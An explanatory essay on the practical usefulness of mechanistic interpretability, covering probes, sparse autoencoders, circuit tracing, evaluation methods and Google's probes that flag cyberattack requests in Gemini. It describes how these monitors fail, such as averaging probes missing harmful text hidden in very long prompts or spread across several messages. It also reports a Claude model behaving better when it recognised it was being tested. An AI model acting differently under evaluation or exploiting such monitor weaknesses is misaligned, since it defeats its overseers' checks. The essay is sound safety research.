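# How useful mechanistic interpretability is for practical problems and for the largest AI models

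## What mechanistic interpretability offers and why its usefulness is doubted

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside trained neural networks. The network behind a chatbot consists of billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them until the outputs score well, without anyone specifying what each weight is for. Researchers examine the weights, and the intermediate numbers the network produces while it runs, to work out how it gets from an input to an output.

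Opinions differ on what counts as mechanistic interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), by members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, defines "mechanistic" as working with a model's internals and "interpretability" as understanding or explaining its behaviour. Under these definitions, altering the internals purely to control a model is mechanistic work but not interpretability, while explaining a model's behaviour from its written reasoning is interpretability but not mechanistic. Arguments about usefulness usually cover all of this work, because the same people do it, often with the same tools.

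### Activations, layers and directions

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, so that the list for "it" can include information about the noun that "it" refers to. Each layer also contains neurons, which work on one position at a time. Heads and neurons add their results to the list at each position, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding one fixed list of numbers, or vector, to the residual stream, multiplied by how strongly the neuron fires. After the last layer, the model converts the final list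 into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and runs again.

An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. The list can have thousands of entries, and reading them one at a time is seldom informative, so researchers treat the whole list as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. A concept corresponds to a direction in that space if activations lie further along the direction when the concept is present. Researchers measure how far along an activation lies by multiplying it by the direction entry by entry and adding up the products.

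Finding a direction can take very little work. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) starts from pairs of prompts, one scoring high on a personality trait and the other low. It subtracts the low prompt's activations from the high prompt's and averages the differences over all the pairs. Whatever the two prompts have in common cancels out, and what remains should be mostly the trait. It may also include anything else that differs between the two sets, which is a common reason why a direction doesn't match its label. Not every concept is represented as a direction. Researchers have found that language models place numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of rotation.

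### What a developer would want from it

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. A developer in that position would like to notice the flattery before customers do, find out what the update changed inside the model, and undo that change without spoiling anything else. Interpretability offers four kinds of operation.

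One is reading a model's activations, for example with a probe, which is a small classifier trained on them to detect some property. Here the developer would collect conversations labelled as flattering or not, record the model's activations on them, train the probe, and then run it on live traffic. A probe detects only properties that someone has labelled. Some newer reading tools relax that requirement, such as the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers.

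A developer who doesn't know what changed might try decomposing the activations instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few components, called latents, drawn from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each latent will stand for one recognisable thing. Single neurons often don't, since many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. It is still unclear how serious this problem is. Shone and Dunlap argue that individual neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed.

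Researchers also use tracing to study how components work together. A circuit is a set of components and connections that jointly carry out an identifiable computation. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give a small example that they present as preliminary. They gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 easy questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When the user first announced a harmful purpose, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance level. They traced the drop to the attention heads, where components that detect harm interact with a component tied to refusal, and the heads then attend less to the correct answer. Turning down that one refusal component raised accuracy to 93%.

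The remaining operation is changing the model, for example by turning a component down. In steering, the developer adds a direction, in this case a flattery direction, to the activations or subtracts it from them while the model runs, leaving the weights unchanged. Model editing permanently alters selected weights to change one fact or behaviour and, ideally, nothing else.

Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, uses the ChatGPT episode to make its case. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* says that OpenAI's expert testers had felt something was "off" before release, and argues that good debugging tools might have let the company trace that feeling to a concrete change in the model. Goodfire may be right, but nobody tested this. OpenAI did reach a diagnosis without looking inside the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*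 (2025) reports that OpenAI blamed training that gave too much influence to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings. Besides the rollback, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists other ordinary remedies, including changes to training and to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Any interpretability tool for this job has to compete with these ordinary methods.

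### Two aims

Some researchers want to reverse-engineer a network completely. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* summarises the programme as splitting the model into interacting components, describing formally what each one computes, and checking by intervention that the description is right. The appeal is that a developer with a complete account could rule out flattery and deception, even in situations that no test covered. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described this kind of completeness when he compared the goal to a highly precise MRI that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model".

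Other researchers want only as much understanding as a particular task requires. For them, a probe that detects flattery is useful even if nobody can explain how the flattery arises. Nanda and colleagues' main example is a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers used a steering vector to suppress much of that recognition and got a more accurate measurement of the model's behaviour. They did so with what the DeepMind team called a "highly incomplete" understanding of what was happening inside the model.

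The two aims call for different evidence. An explanation that covers a tenth of what a component does may be enough to build a working flattery detector, but it is a poor basis for ruling out hidden behaviour.

### What "useful" can mean

People who argue about whether interpretability is useful often have different questions in mind, such as whether a finding is true, whether it helps anyone do a task, or whether it helps more than a simpler method would. Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the others.

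An explanation of what a neuron does is harder to verify than it looks. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between researchers, discusses a neuron that fires on French text. One sceptical reply is that the neuron may actually do something inexplicable that only comes up when the text is French. Models contain several such neurons, which are very unlikely to all do the same job, so the label "French" probably leaves out most of what each one contributes.

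Researchers can measure how much a label leaves out by replacing a component's output with what the explanation predicts, then checking how much of the model's performance survives compared with replacing that output with a constant average. The participants applied this test to induction heads, which are among the field's best-known discoveries. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever came next that time. Taken strictly, that description recovered perhaps 10 to 20% of what the heads contribute. The best case anyone could offer was a head that suppresses the copying of earlier words in GPT-2 Small, a very small model by current standards. A loose description of that head recovered 77%, and a more specific one recovered 30 to 40%. A label can therefore be true and still leave out most of what a component does.

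A finding can also be true and have no obvious use. Goel and colleagues confirmed their explanation of the wrong answers by intervening on the model, which is better evidence than most labels have. But a developer who applied the same intervention would restore correct answers for users who had just stated a harmful purpose. The developer probably wants the model to refuse openly instead of giving a wrong answer. The experiment doesn't achieve that, though it might suggest where to look.

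An intervention can also work when the explanation of why it works is wrong. Nanda and colleagues raise this worry about the Sonnet test, in which subtracting the "being tested" direction made the model behave worse. If that direction also carried concepts related to bad behaviour, subtracting it could have caused the misconduct it seemed to uncover. They doubt that this happened but say it is important to check.

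Many claims that mechanistic interpretability is useful in practice are weaker when it is compared with simpler methods, because those methods are easy to apply. A developer can change the prompt, retrain the model on better examples, or have another model read the conversations. If adding one sentence to the system prompt stops a model's flattery as well as a steering vector does, the developer doesn't need the vector, even though it works.

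### How the doubt arose

Hopes for mechanistic interpretability rose quickly in 2023. In October, Anthropic's team published *Towards Monosemanticity* on its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, showing that a sparse autoencoder could extract many recognisable latents from a small language model. The method offered a way around superposition, which was possibly the main obstacle to interpreting networks, and other groups began using it.

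The dialogue about the French neuron followed soon after and already contained the main objection. Even the participant who defended the field agreed that it was not yet useful for anything outside interpretability itself. The sceptical side then argued that partial explanations are worth less than they seem, because most of a language model's performance on ordinary text comes from abilities that weak models share, such as correct grammar. By a rough calculation, an explanation that captured less than about 98% of GPT-4's improvement over crude word statistics would describe a model no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The unexplained remainder could then include all the abilities that make a strong model worth worrying about.

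The defender found this compelling but didn't accept the threshold. Strong models may differ from weak ones mainly in a few crucial places, which can be studied directly without explaining everything else. The measurement may also be unfair, since replacing a component disturbs the rest of the network in ways unrelated to the quality of the explanation. But the defender conceded that the threshold might be 99.9% for the most ambitious plan, which is to list every concept in a model and so rule out a deceptive one. The objection is therefore a serious problem for complete reverse-engineering, but much less of one for work that serves a narrower task.

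The DeepMind team, which had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, wrote in December 2025 that it had "been disappointed by the amount of progress made by ambitious mech interp work", its own included. One reason was that the team had judged its autoencoders by how closely they reproduced a model's activations with few latents, and found that it could learn little from a better score about what the tools were good for. The other reasons were technical. Sparse autoencoders leave a persistent error, and when researchers build larger ones, they find new concepts in what had counted as error. When a researcher disables one component of a network, others compensate, which makes it harder to test what the disabled part was doing. Current models also write long chains of reasoning and call outside tools, so the computation that needs explaining extends far beyond a single pass through the layers.

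Nanda and colleagues suspect that networks contain some structure that people can understand, which explains the field's successes, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, on which the field has made little progress. They still consider full reverse-engineering one reasonable bet among several. A long-standing critic, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

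Academic researchers made similar complaints. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, acknowledges substantial progress in explaining models but finds that the field's methods "rarely connect understanding to action". Orgad and colleagues (2026) report that interpretability work is often seen as lacking practical impact. Goodfire is more optimistic. It points out that researchers can observe every number in a network and repeat any experiment at will, which no biologist can do with a cell, and guesses that fewer than 150 people in the world work on the problem full time. These are good reasons to expect progress eventually, but they don't show whether today's tools work better than improving the prompt.

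Anthropic's team, long the most closely associated with the ambitious programme, also changed course, though it gives different reasons. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, and that it now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He attributes the change mostly to a growing need for methods that look inside models. Newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down, so people who monitor them by reading their output may catch less.

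## How to test whether an interpretability result is useful

A team that wants its work to affect safety within 18 months needs a way to tell whether a result has helped. Critics have complained for years that the field lacks one. In February 2023, Stephen Casper began *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of 12 posts about the gap between interpretability research and its use in engineering. Casper mainly blamed weak evaluation. He argued that researchers tended to judge an explanation by whether it looked right, or by an ad hoc measure, and seldom asked whether it helped with a task an engineer would care about.

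### A test in six steps

Suppose a developer has built a probe to detect flattery. To find out whether it is useful, the developer should name the decision the probe will change, choose a measurable task that stands in for the real goal, and compare the probe with the simplest alternatives. The developer should then repeat the comparison on unfamiliar data, check for side effects and add up the cost. These steps aren't specific to interpretability, but researchers in the field often skip some of them, and a reader can usually tell which.

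The decision might be whether to release a new version of the model. The developer could commit in advance to holding back any version that flatters users more than the current one. Papers that skip this step tend to end by saying that their findings "could inform safety research", which *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) gives as its example of a vague suggestion. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of how common this is. The researchers had a language model answer questions about 617 papers on explaining AI models from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, while only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. The answers also showed that 76% demonstrated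 or at least discussed a practical benefit, so most researchers do have some use in mind. These percentages are approximate, because the language model agreed with the researchers on only 22 of the 25 answers they checked.

Developers often can't test the real goal directly, so they need a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for that goal. For example, a developer can count how often the model agrees with a user's false claim as a proxy for all the harm that flattery does. Researchers skip this step when they score a tool only on its own properties, such as how tidy an autoencoder's latents look.

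Researchers should try simple alternatives, or baselines, early because they take little effort and may make further investigation unnecessary. A results table in which every row is an interpretability method is a sign that they haven't tried any. Orgad and colleagues call this habit "grading on a curve". Prompting and fine-tuning often did better than the interpretability methods on AxBench, a benchmark for steering.

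A probe trained to detect flattery in feedback on student essays may miss it in feedback on business plans. The developer should therefore test the probe under distribution shift, on conversations unlike those used to build it. Results are suspect when the training and test examples come from the same template. They may also fail to carry over to real use if the experiment is much simpler. Orgad and colleagues point out that many studies of language models look at the prediction of a single token, whereas users receive long answers.

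A probe's side effects are the harmless conversations it flags. For a method that changes the model, side effects include any damage to its other behaviour, so a paper that reports only the target behaviour is incomplete. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, cites a study in which changing a very small number of neurons substantially damaged a model's general command of language.

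Interpretability work requires computing power, the time of people who understand the tools, and access to the model's weights, which outsiders lack for many of the leading models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that training each autoencoder for a single layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, took about 12 hours on one data-centre graphics processor. Larger models have more layers and longer activation vectors.

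Practitioners pay attention to how much effort a method takes, sometimes more than to whether it works. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 53% had chosen a method partly because it was well documented or easy to implement, and 29% partly because it had rigorous research behind it. Roughly three quarters said the method had helped at least moderately, yet 44% said they had difficulty knowing how to check an explanation's quality. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a method works, and satisfied users may also have been more likely to answer the survey.

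### What "actionable" means

Orgad and colleagues turn this kind of test into a standard for the whole field. They call interpretability work actionable if its insights about a model guide decisions that people would not otherwise have made, toward goals outside interpretability. A flattery probe that only confirms what users' complaints have already shown doesn't meet this standard, however accurate it is.

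They rate work on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, and validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. Their example of work low on both is a 2021 paper that described part of each layer as a memory that stores values under keys. It recommended no action, but other researchers later used the idea to build methods for editing facts in a model, which rate highly on both. Work can also be concrete without being validated, for example if it proposes an exact change to training that nobody has tried.

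Their checklist for researchers has six items:

1. Define a clear goal.
2. Identify the audience, such as developers, doctors or regulators.
3. Propose concrete actions.
4. Carry out the action and measure its effects.
5. Use realistic settings, including large models and data that isn't synthetic.
6. Judge success by actionability. The result should beat standard baselines, hold up when the setting changes, leave unrelated abilities intact and give its audience explanations they can use.

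The checklist pays more attention to the audience than the six steps above do, but it has no separate item for cost.

Orgad and colleagues attribute the lack of practical impact to three kinds of barriers. The first is incentives, since reviewers accept papers for a novel method alone and may dismiss an application as "merely engineering". The second is methodology, including vague findings, toy tasks and missing comparisons. The third is deployment, because the tools require expertise and access to weights that most potential users lack.

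Reviewers for a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability flagged 21.8% of the submitted papers as insufficiently actionable. The figure is striking because people who submit to such a workshop presumably think their work is practical. But one reviewer's complaint was enough to count a paper, and there is no comparable figure for other venues.

Orgad and colleagues call exploratory work "imperative" and don't ask every paper to be useful immediately. They also concede that their success stories are a small fraction of the literature. David Bau, an interpretability researcher, objects that nobody yet knows which techniques will matter, and so defends research driven by curiosity. Orgad and colleagues largely agree, but reply that the field can keep track of usefulness without requiring it of everyone. Other critics think safety is the only goal worth pursuing, and some of them worry that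 interpretability will also make models more capable. Orgad and colleagues prefer a standard that counts both safety and performance, but this preference reflects different values more than it rebuts the critics.

The objection that actionable interpretability may not be achievable is harder to answer. Its proponents admit that for many lines of research there is no decisive evidence that interpretability beats the alternatives with little extra effort. They reply that the field is young and that some examples already work. These examples show that useful results are possible, but not that a typical project is likely to produce one.

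### When the score improves and the goal doesn't

A proxy task can also fail. Researchers keep adjusting a method until its score rises, and even if nobody cheats, the score may rise for reasons unrelated to the goal.

The DeepMind team scored sparse autoencoders by how closely they reproduce a model's activations. A high score is supposed to mean that the latents match the concepts the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from known directions. They created 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 of them to make each activation, using some directions far more often than others, as in real models. Four leading autoencoder designs all reproduced about 71% of the variation in these activations, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. The recovered directions were almost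 all among the most common, since an autoencoder can score well on those and ignore the rest. This is worrying for safety because a concept such as deception might be rare in ordinary text.

Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so researchers tested autoencoders there by fixing part of each one at random values, or keeping it close to them, and training only the rest. If the usual scores measure whether an autoencoder has learned a model's concepts, this restriction should lower them a lot. On Gemma 2 2B, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for how interpretable their latents were, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting concepts with a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 at making targeted edits. Fully trained autoencoders may still have learned something real, but we can't tell from these scores.

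Researchers can run this check on almost any proxy by deliberately breaking what the score should measure and seeing whether the score falls. The check doesn't show whether success on the proxy carries over to the real goal. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list "the proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems.

### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

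In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Activity at some points in the salmon's brain appeared to predict the emotional content of the pictures. A scanner measures so many points that a few will match the pictures by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar failures in AI research. Probes, sparse autoencoders and methods for finding circuits have all produced plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks, which have the structure of a real model but no training. One study the paper cites is *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025).

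Even a network with random weights passes on information about its input. A film review containing "dreadful" produces different activations from one containing "delightful", and a probe can learn to tell them apart. The probe's success then shows only that the review contained the information, and is not evidence of what the network learned in training.

The remedy is to apply the same method to many random versions of the network and count how often they do as well as the trained one. With B random networks, the estimated probability of getting such a good result from a random network is:

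p = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the conventional threshold of 0.05. The check can therefore take fairly little computing. Researchers can reduce this further by randomising only some layers, or by keeping the network and shuffling the labels, though each variant tests something slightly different.

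*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* runs this test with 100 random networks in each of three experiments. In BERT, an older and much smaller language model, probes for whether a film review was positive scored well above chance at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers.

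The remaining experiment revisited evidence that language models learn a map of the world. In a small model, Pythia-160M, a probe could predict the coordinates of places from the numbers the model looks up for each token before its first layer runs. It scored about 0.45, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average location. The score fell to about 0.38 after a pass through random layers, but trained layers did clearly better than random ones by the end. So the layers learn some geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

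This test is easy to pass, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same trained network. Suppose that components A and B each copy the input, and the network answers "yes" if either is active. A researcher who disables B sees no change and may conclude that A is the circuit, while another who disables A may conclude that it is B. Both explanations pass the usual check. To discover that both components matter, someone has to switch each one on when it would normally be off. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore asks researchers to state exactly which behaviour and inputs they are explaining, and to report their uncertainty and every explanation that fits equally well. It exempts exploratory work, which generates hypotheses for others to test.

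### What the MIB benchmark measures

Until recently, researchers often tested each new method in their own way, which made methods hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built a common benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). Its main tasks are completing a sentence with the right name, doing two-digit arithmetic, and answering simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The largest model it uses is Llama 3.1 8B, which is small by current standards. Some of the test data is private, so researchers can't tune their methods to it.

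One half of the benchmark tests whether a method can find the circuit responsible for a task. The evaluators replace everything outside the proposed circuit with activations from a different input, then measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives:

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

Here each term is the strength of that preference when only the named part is left intact. A circuit that behaves just like the full model scores 1. Mueller and colleagues measure circuits of ten sizes and report their average distance from 1, so lower is better. On the name task in Llama 3.1, the average distance was 0.74 for random circuits and 0.01 for the best methods. These methods use gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, because testing every connection separately takes too long in larger models. On the harder science questions, the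 distance was again 0.74 for random circuits, but 0.18 for the best method.

The other half of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice list. The evaluators copy the relevant part of an activation from one prompt into another and see whether the answer changes as it should. In Llama 3.1, a method that learns a direction specifically for the variable succeeded 77% of the time, averaged over layers. Selecting individual entries of the activation succeeded 66% of the time, selecting latents from a sparse autoencoder 58%, and copying the whole activation 46%. The autoencoders were no better than individual entries on the other tasks either. No method found convincing evidence of a "carry the one" variable in addition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that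 entrants in a later competition built on the benchmark got better results by combining several circuit-finding methods and by looking for variables with non-linear methods.

These results are good evidence that some methods locate things much better than chance and that researchers can measure progress, but they don't show that locating things helps anyone. MIB has fixed tasks, unseen data and a random control, but no practical decision depends on the score, and it includes no methods from outside interpretability for comparison. Mueller and colleagues say they aim to find the best localisation methods "regardless of downstream application". The poor result for autoencoders is also limited, because it concerns variables the researchers already knew to look for, while many people want autoencoders for finding concepts that nobody has thought of.

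### An invented example

Suppose a developer trains a probe to detect harmful requests and tests it on 1,000 requests, half of them harmful. The probe is right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe trained on a randomly initialised copy of the model is right 88% of the time, and a filter that looks for suspicious words is right 91%.

Comparing the score with the 50% expected from guessing shows very little. The higher score means the activations contain information about whether a request is harmful, but the text of the request contains that information too.

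The four-point lead over the random network suggests that training made harmfulness slightly easier to read from the activations. To be confident of that, the developer would need to test at least 20 random networks and see none reach 92%. Even that wouldn't show that the model has a concept of harm and uses it to decide how to respond. The probe might be detecting a topic that often comes up in harmful requests, and nobody has intervened on the model to find out.

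The probe scored one point higher than the word filter, a difference of ten requests. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points, so the developer has no good evidence that the probe is better. The filter is also simpler and needs less compute, so based on these results the developer should use it.

The choice could change under distribution shift. Suppose the developer rewords the harmful requests to avoid suspicious words, and the filter falls to 60% while the probe falls only to 85%. The probe is then worth using. But if the probe on the random network also scores 85%, the trained model's activations add nothing, and a simple classifier trained on the text might do just as well.

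Comparing a probe with one on a random network tests whether it reveals something about the trained model, while comparing it with a word filter tests whether it is useful as a filter. A probe on a random network that was right 99% of the time would work very well as a filter, even though it would explain nothing about the trained model.

### Useful or indispensable

Even if a probe beats the word filter, a second language model that reads every request might be just as accurate but cost more to run, in which case the probe would be useful but not necessary. Zhang and colleagues, whose survey is otherwise a guide to improving models with interpretability, write that it "remains unclear whether MI is indispensable for any downstream task". Mechanistic interpretability may only ever be an alternative or a complement to other methods.

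For most practical purposes, it doesn't matter whether another method could replace interpretability, since engineers rely on plenty of tools that they could replace. It matters a great deal for the argument that advanced AI can't be made safe without interpretability. Orgad and colleagues make a version of this argument, saying that alignment concerns what a model is optimising for, so nobody can fully establish it without looking inside the model. This is plausible, because a model could behave well in every test for the wrong reasons. But it only shows that testing behaviour has a limit, not that interpretability can go beyond it.

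To show that interpretability is indispensable for a task, researchers would need to succeed at it by looking inside the model and find that equally determined people fail using only the model's inputs and outputs. Even that conclusion would be provisional, since someone might later find a prompt that works.

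## Detecting harmful requests in deployed models

Google and Anthropic train their models to refuse help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but users can sometimes get around a refusal. The companies therefore add a monitor that checks requests, answers or both, and can block them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, describes a monitor made of two extra language models, one that checks the request and one that checks the answer. The monitor added about 23% to the computation needed to run the main model and refused 0.38% of production traffic.

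A probe takes much less computation, because it reuses activations that the main model has already computed. The fullest public account of building one for a leading model is *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has used their findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini. These requests are difficult to identify because a security engineer looking for a weakness in her own company's software may type almost the same words as someone planning to break into it.

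### Building a probe for Gemini

Security experts selected and labelled harmful requests, along with harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax data breach happened. The team calls the harmless lookalikes "hard negatives". The team also used ordinary prompts that had nothing to do with security. The training set was small, at about 3,200 examples, and its attack prompts were all shorter than 10,000 tokens.

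The researchers then ran each prompt through Gemini and saved the activations from a layer halfway through the model. A probe combines the activations for all the tokens in a prompt S into one score, f(S), and converts that score into a probability p between 0 and 1 that the prompt is harmful. Training adjusts the probe to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[ℓ log p + (1 − ℓ) log(1 − p)]

Here ℓ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. For a harmful prompt, the loss is about 0.1 if the probe assigns a 0.9 probability of being harmful, and about 2.3 if it assigns 0.1. Confident mistakes therefore increase the loss the most. Training the probe doesn't change Gemini's weights.

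A probe's performance depends partly on the random values it starts training from, so the team trained 100 copies of each design and kept the one that did best on a separate validation set. This helped a little, but choosing a better design helped over ten times as much.

The probe flags a prompt when the probability it assigns exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless prompts. Finally, the researchers chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error on the validation set, with a weight of 50 for flagging ordinary prompts, 5 for missing attacks and 2 for flagging hard negatives. Nearly all real traffic is harmless, so even a low false positive rate on ordinary prompts affects many people. The team considered it acceptable to flag an occasional harmless security question.

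The test scores that Kramár and colleagues report correspond to this formula:

weighted error = (50 × A + 2 × B + 5 × C) / 57

When the researchers prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the requests, its false positive rate averaged 0.5% on ordinary prompts and 16.9% on hard negatives, and its false negative rate averaged 11.5% over five sets of attacks. Its weighted error was 2.04%. Differences in weighted error look smaller than they are, because even a monitor that never flagged anything would have a weighted error of only 8.8%.

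### Why averaging loses a short passage

The simplest design is the mean linear probe. It learns a single direction w, measures how far each token's activation xⱼ lies along it, and averages the results over the n tokens in the prompt:

f(S) = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

Suppose each token in a harmful passage scores 10 and every other token scores −1. If the passage makes up 50 tokens of a 100-token prompt, the average is 4.5, and the probe flags the prompt. If the same 50 tokens sit inside 900,000 tokens of harmless code, the average is −0.999, close to the −1 that the code would score alone, because there are too few harmful tokens to change it much.

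An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others. It first passes each activation through a small neural network to get a shorter list of numbers, yⱼ. Each of its heads then uses one learned vector, q, to decide how much a token counts and another, v, to score it:

f(S) = Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ) (vₕ·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ) ]

The part in square brackets is a weighted average over tokens, and the outer sum adds up the heads. The weighting helps, but it too fails if the prompt is long enough. If q·y is higher by 5 for harmful tokens than for harmless ones, a head gives each harmful token 148 times the weight of a harmless one. The 50 harmful tokens then have 99% of the total weight in the 100-token prompt, but less than 1% in the long one.

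Kramár and colleagues' selected design, the max-of-rolling-means attention probe, takes the weighted average over short windows instead. For one head and a window of ten tokens ending at position t, the calculation is:

mean(t) = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ, for j from t − 9 to t

f(S) = the largest mean(t) anywhere in the prompt

Here αⱼ is a token's attention weight and vⱼ is its score. Ten harmful tokens in a row now score 10 however much code surrounds them. But a longer prompt contains more windows, so there are more chances for a harmless window to score highly by accident. One of the team's variants, which used the highest-scoring token for each of 20 heads, flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

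Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts also worked, cutting the share of long attacks it missed from 87.88% to 1.34%. But the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory, and moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive. That matters to a team that wants to try many designs and retrain whenever the data changes.

### How well the Gemini probes worked

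To make the long test prompts, the researchers surrounded requests with code from public repositories. The table shows some of their results.

| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.01% | 13.42% | 2.21% |
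| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 2.38% |
| Max-of-rolling-means probe (selected) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.37% | 55.41% | 3.71% |
| Mean linear probe | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 6.18% |

The selected probe missed as many short attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash did and half as many long ones. But it missed 26% of attacks in conversations that turn harmful over several messages, compared with 14% for Flash.

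Kramár and colleagues write at one point that one of their probes outperforms all the language models, but in their main results, Flash and Pro both had a lower weighted error than every probe. The differences are small compared with the error bars, so it is fair to call the best probes roughly comparable to these two models. The probes also cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model.

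The ranking also depends on the weights. In an earlier version of the analysis, which gave a missed attack a weight of 1 instead of 5, the selected design scored 0.88%, ahead of Pro at 0.94% and Flash at 1.32%. Developers can adjust a probe's threshold to suit the weights they choose, whereas the prompted models gave fixed yes-or-no answers. But the probe got this better score by flagging less, and it missed 17% of short attacks and 39% of multi-message ones. A developer who cares mainly about stopping attacks wouldn't want that setting.

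The results may understate how well the mean linear probe can perform. On 12 public datasets, the team's linear probe had a median score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a standard linear classifier from earlier research scored 0.94. The researchers think this is because they had tuned their training for larger probes. Poor tuning may account for some of the gap on short attacks, but it can't explain why averaging missed 99% of long ones.

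The researchers also searched for better designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite code and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probes. The final design had a weighted error of 2.53%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the selected probe's. The search arrived at taking a maximum over tokens without being given the idea.

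### Why most alarms are false

On short prompts, the selected probe has a false positive rate of 0.7% and a false negative rate of 8.6%. If a service received a million short requests and 100 of them were harmful, the probe would catch about 91 of the harmful requests and wrongly flag about 7,000 harmless ones. Only about one in 78 flagged requests would be harmful.

If the service refused every flagged request, it would refuse 7,000 legitimate requests to stop 91 harmful ones. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009% with no increase in missed attacks. No probe in the table comes close to that.

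A probe that takes little compute is more useful for deciding which requests to check further. In this arrangement, called a cascade, a language model can check only the 7,100 flagged requests instead of all one million, which cuts the number it reads by more than 99%.

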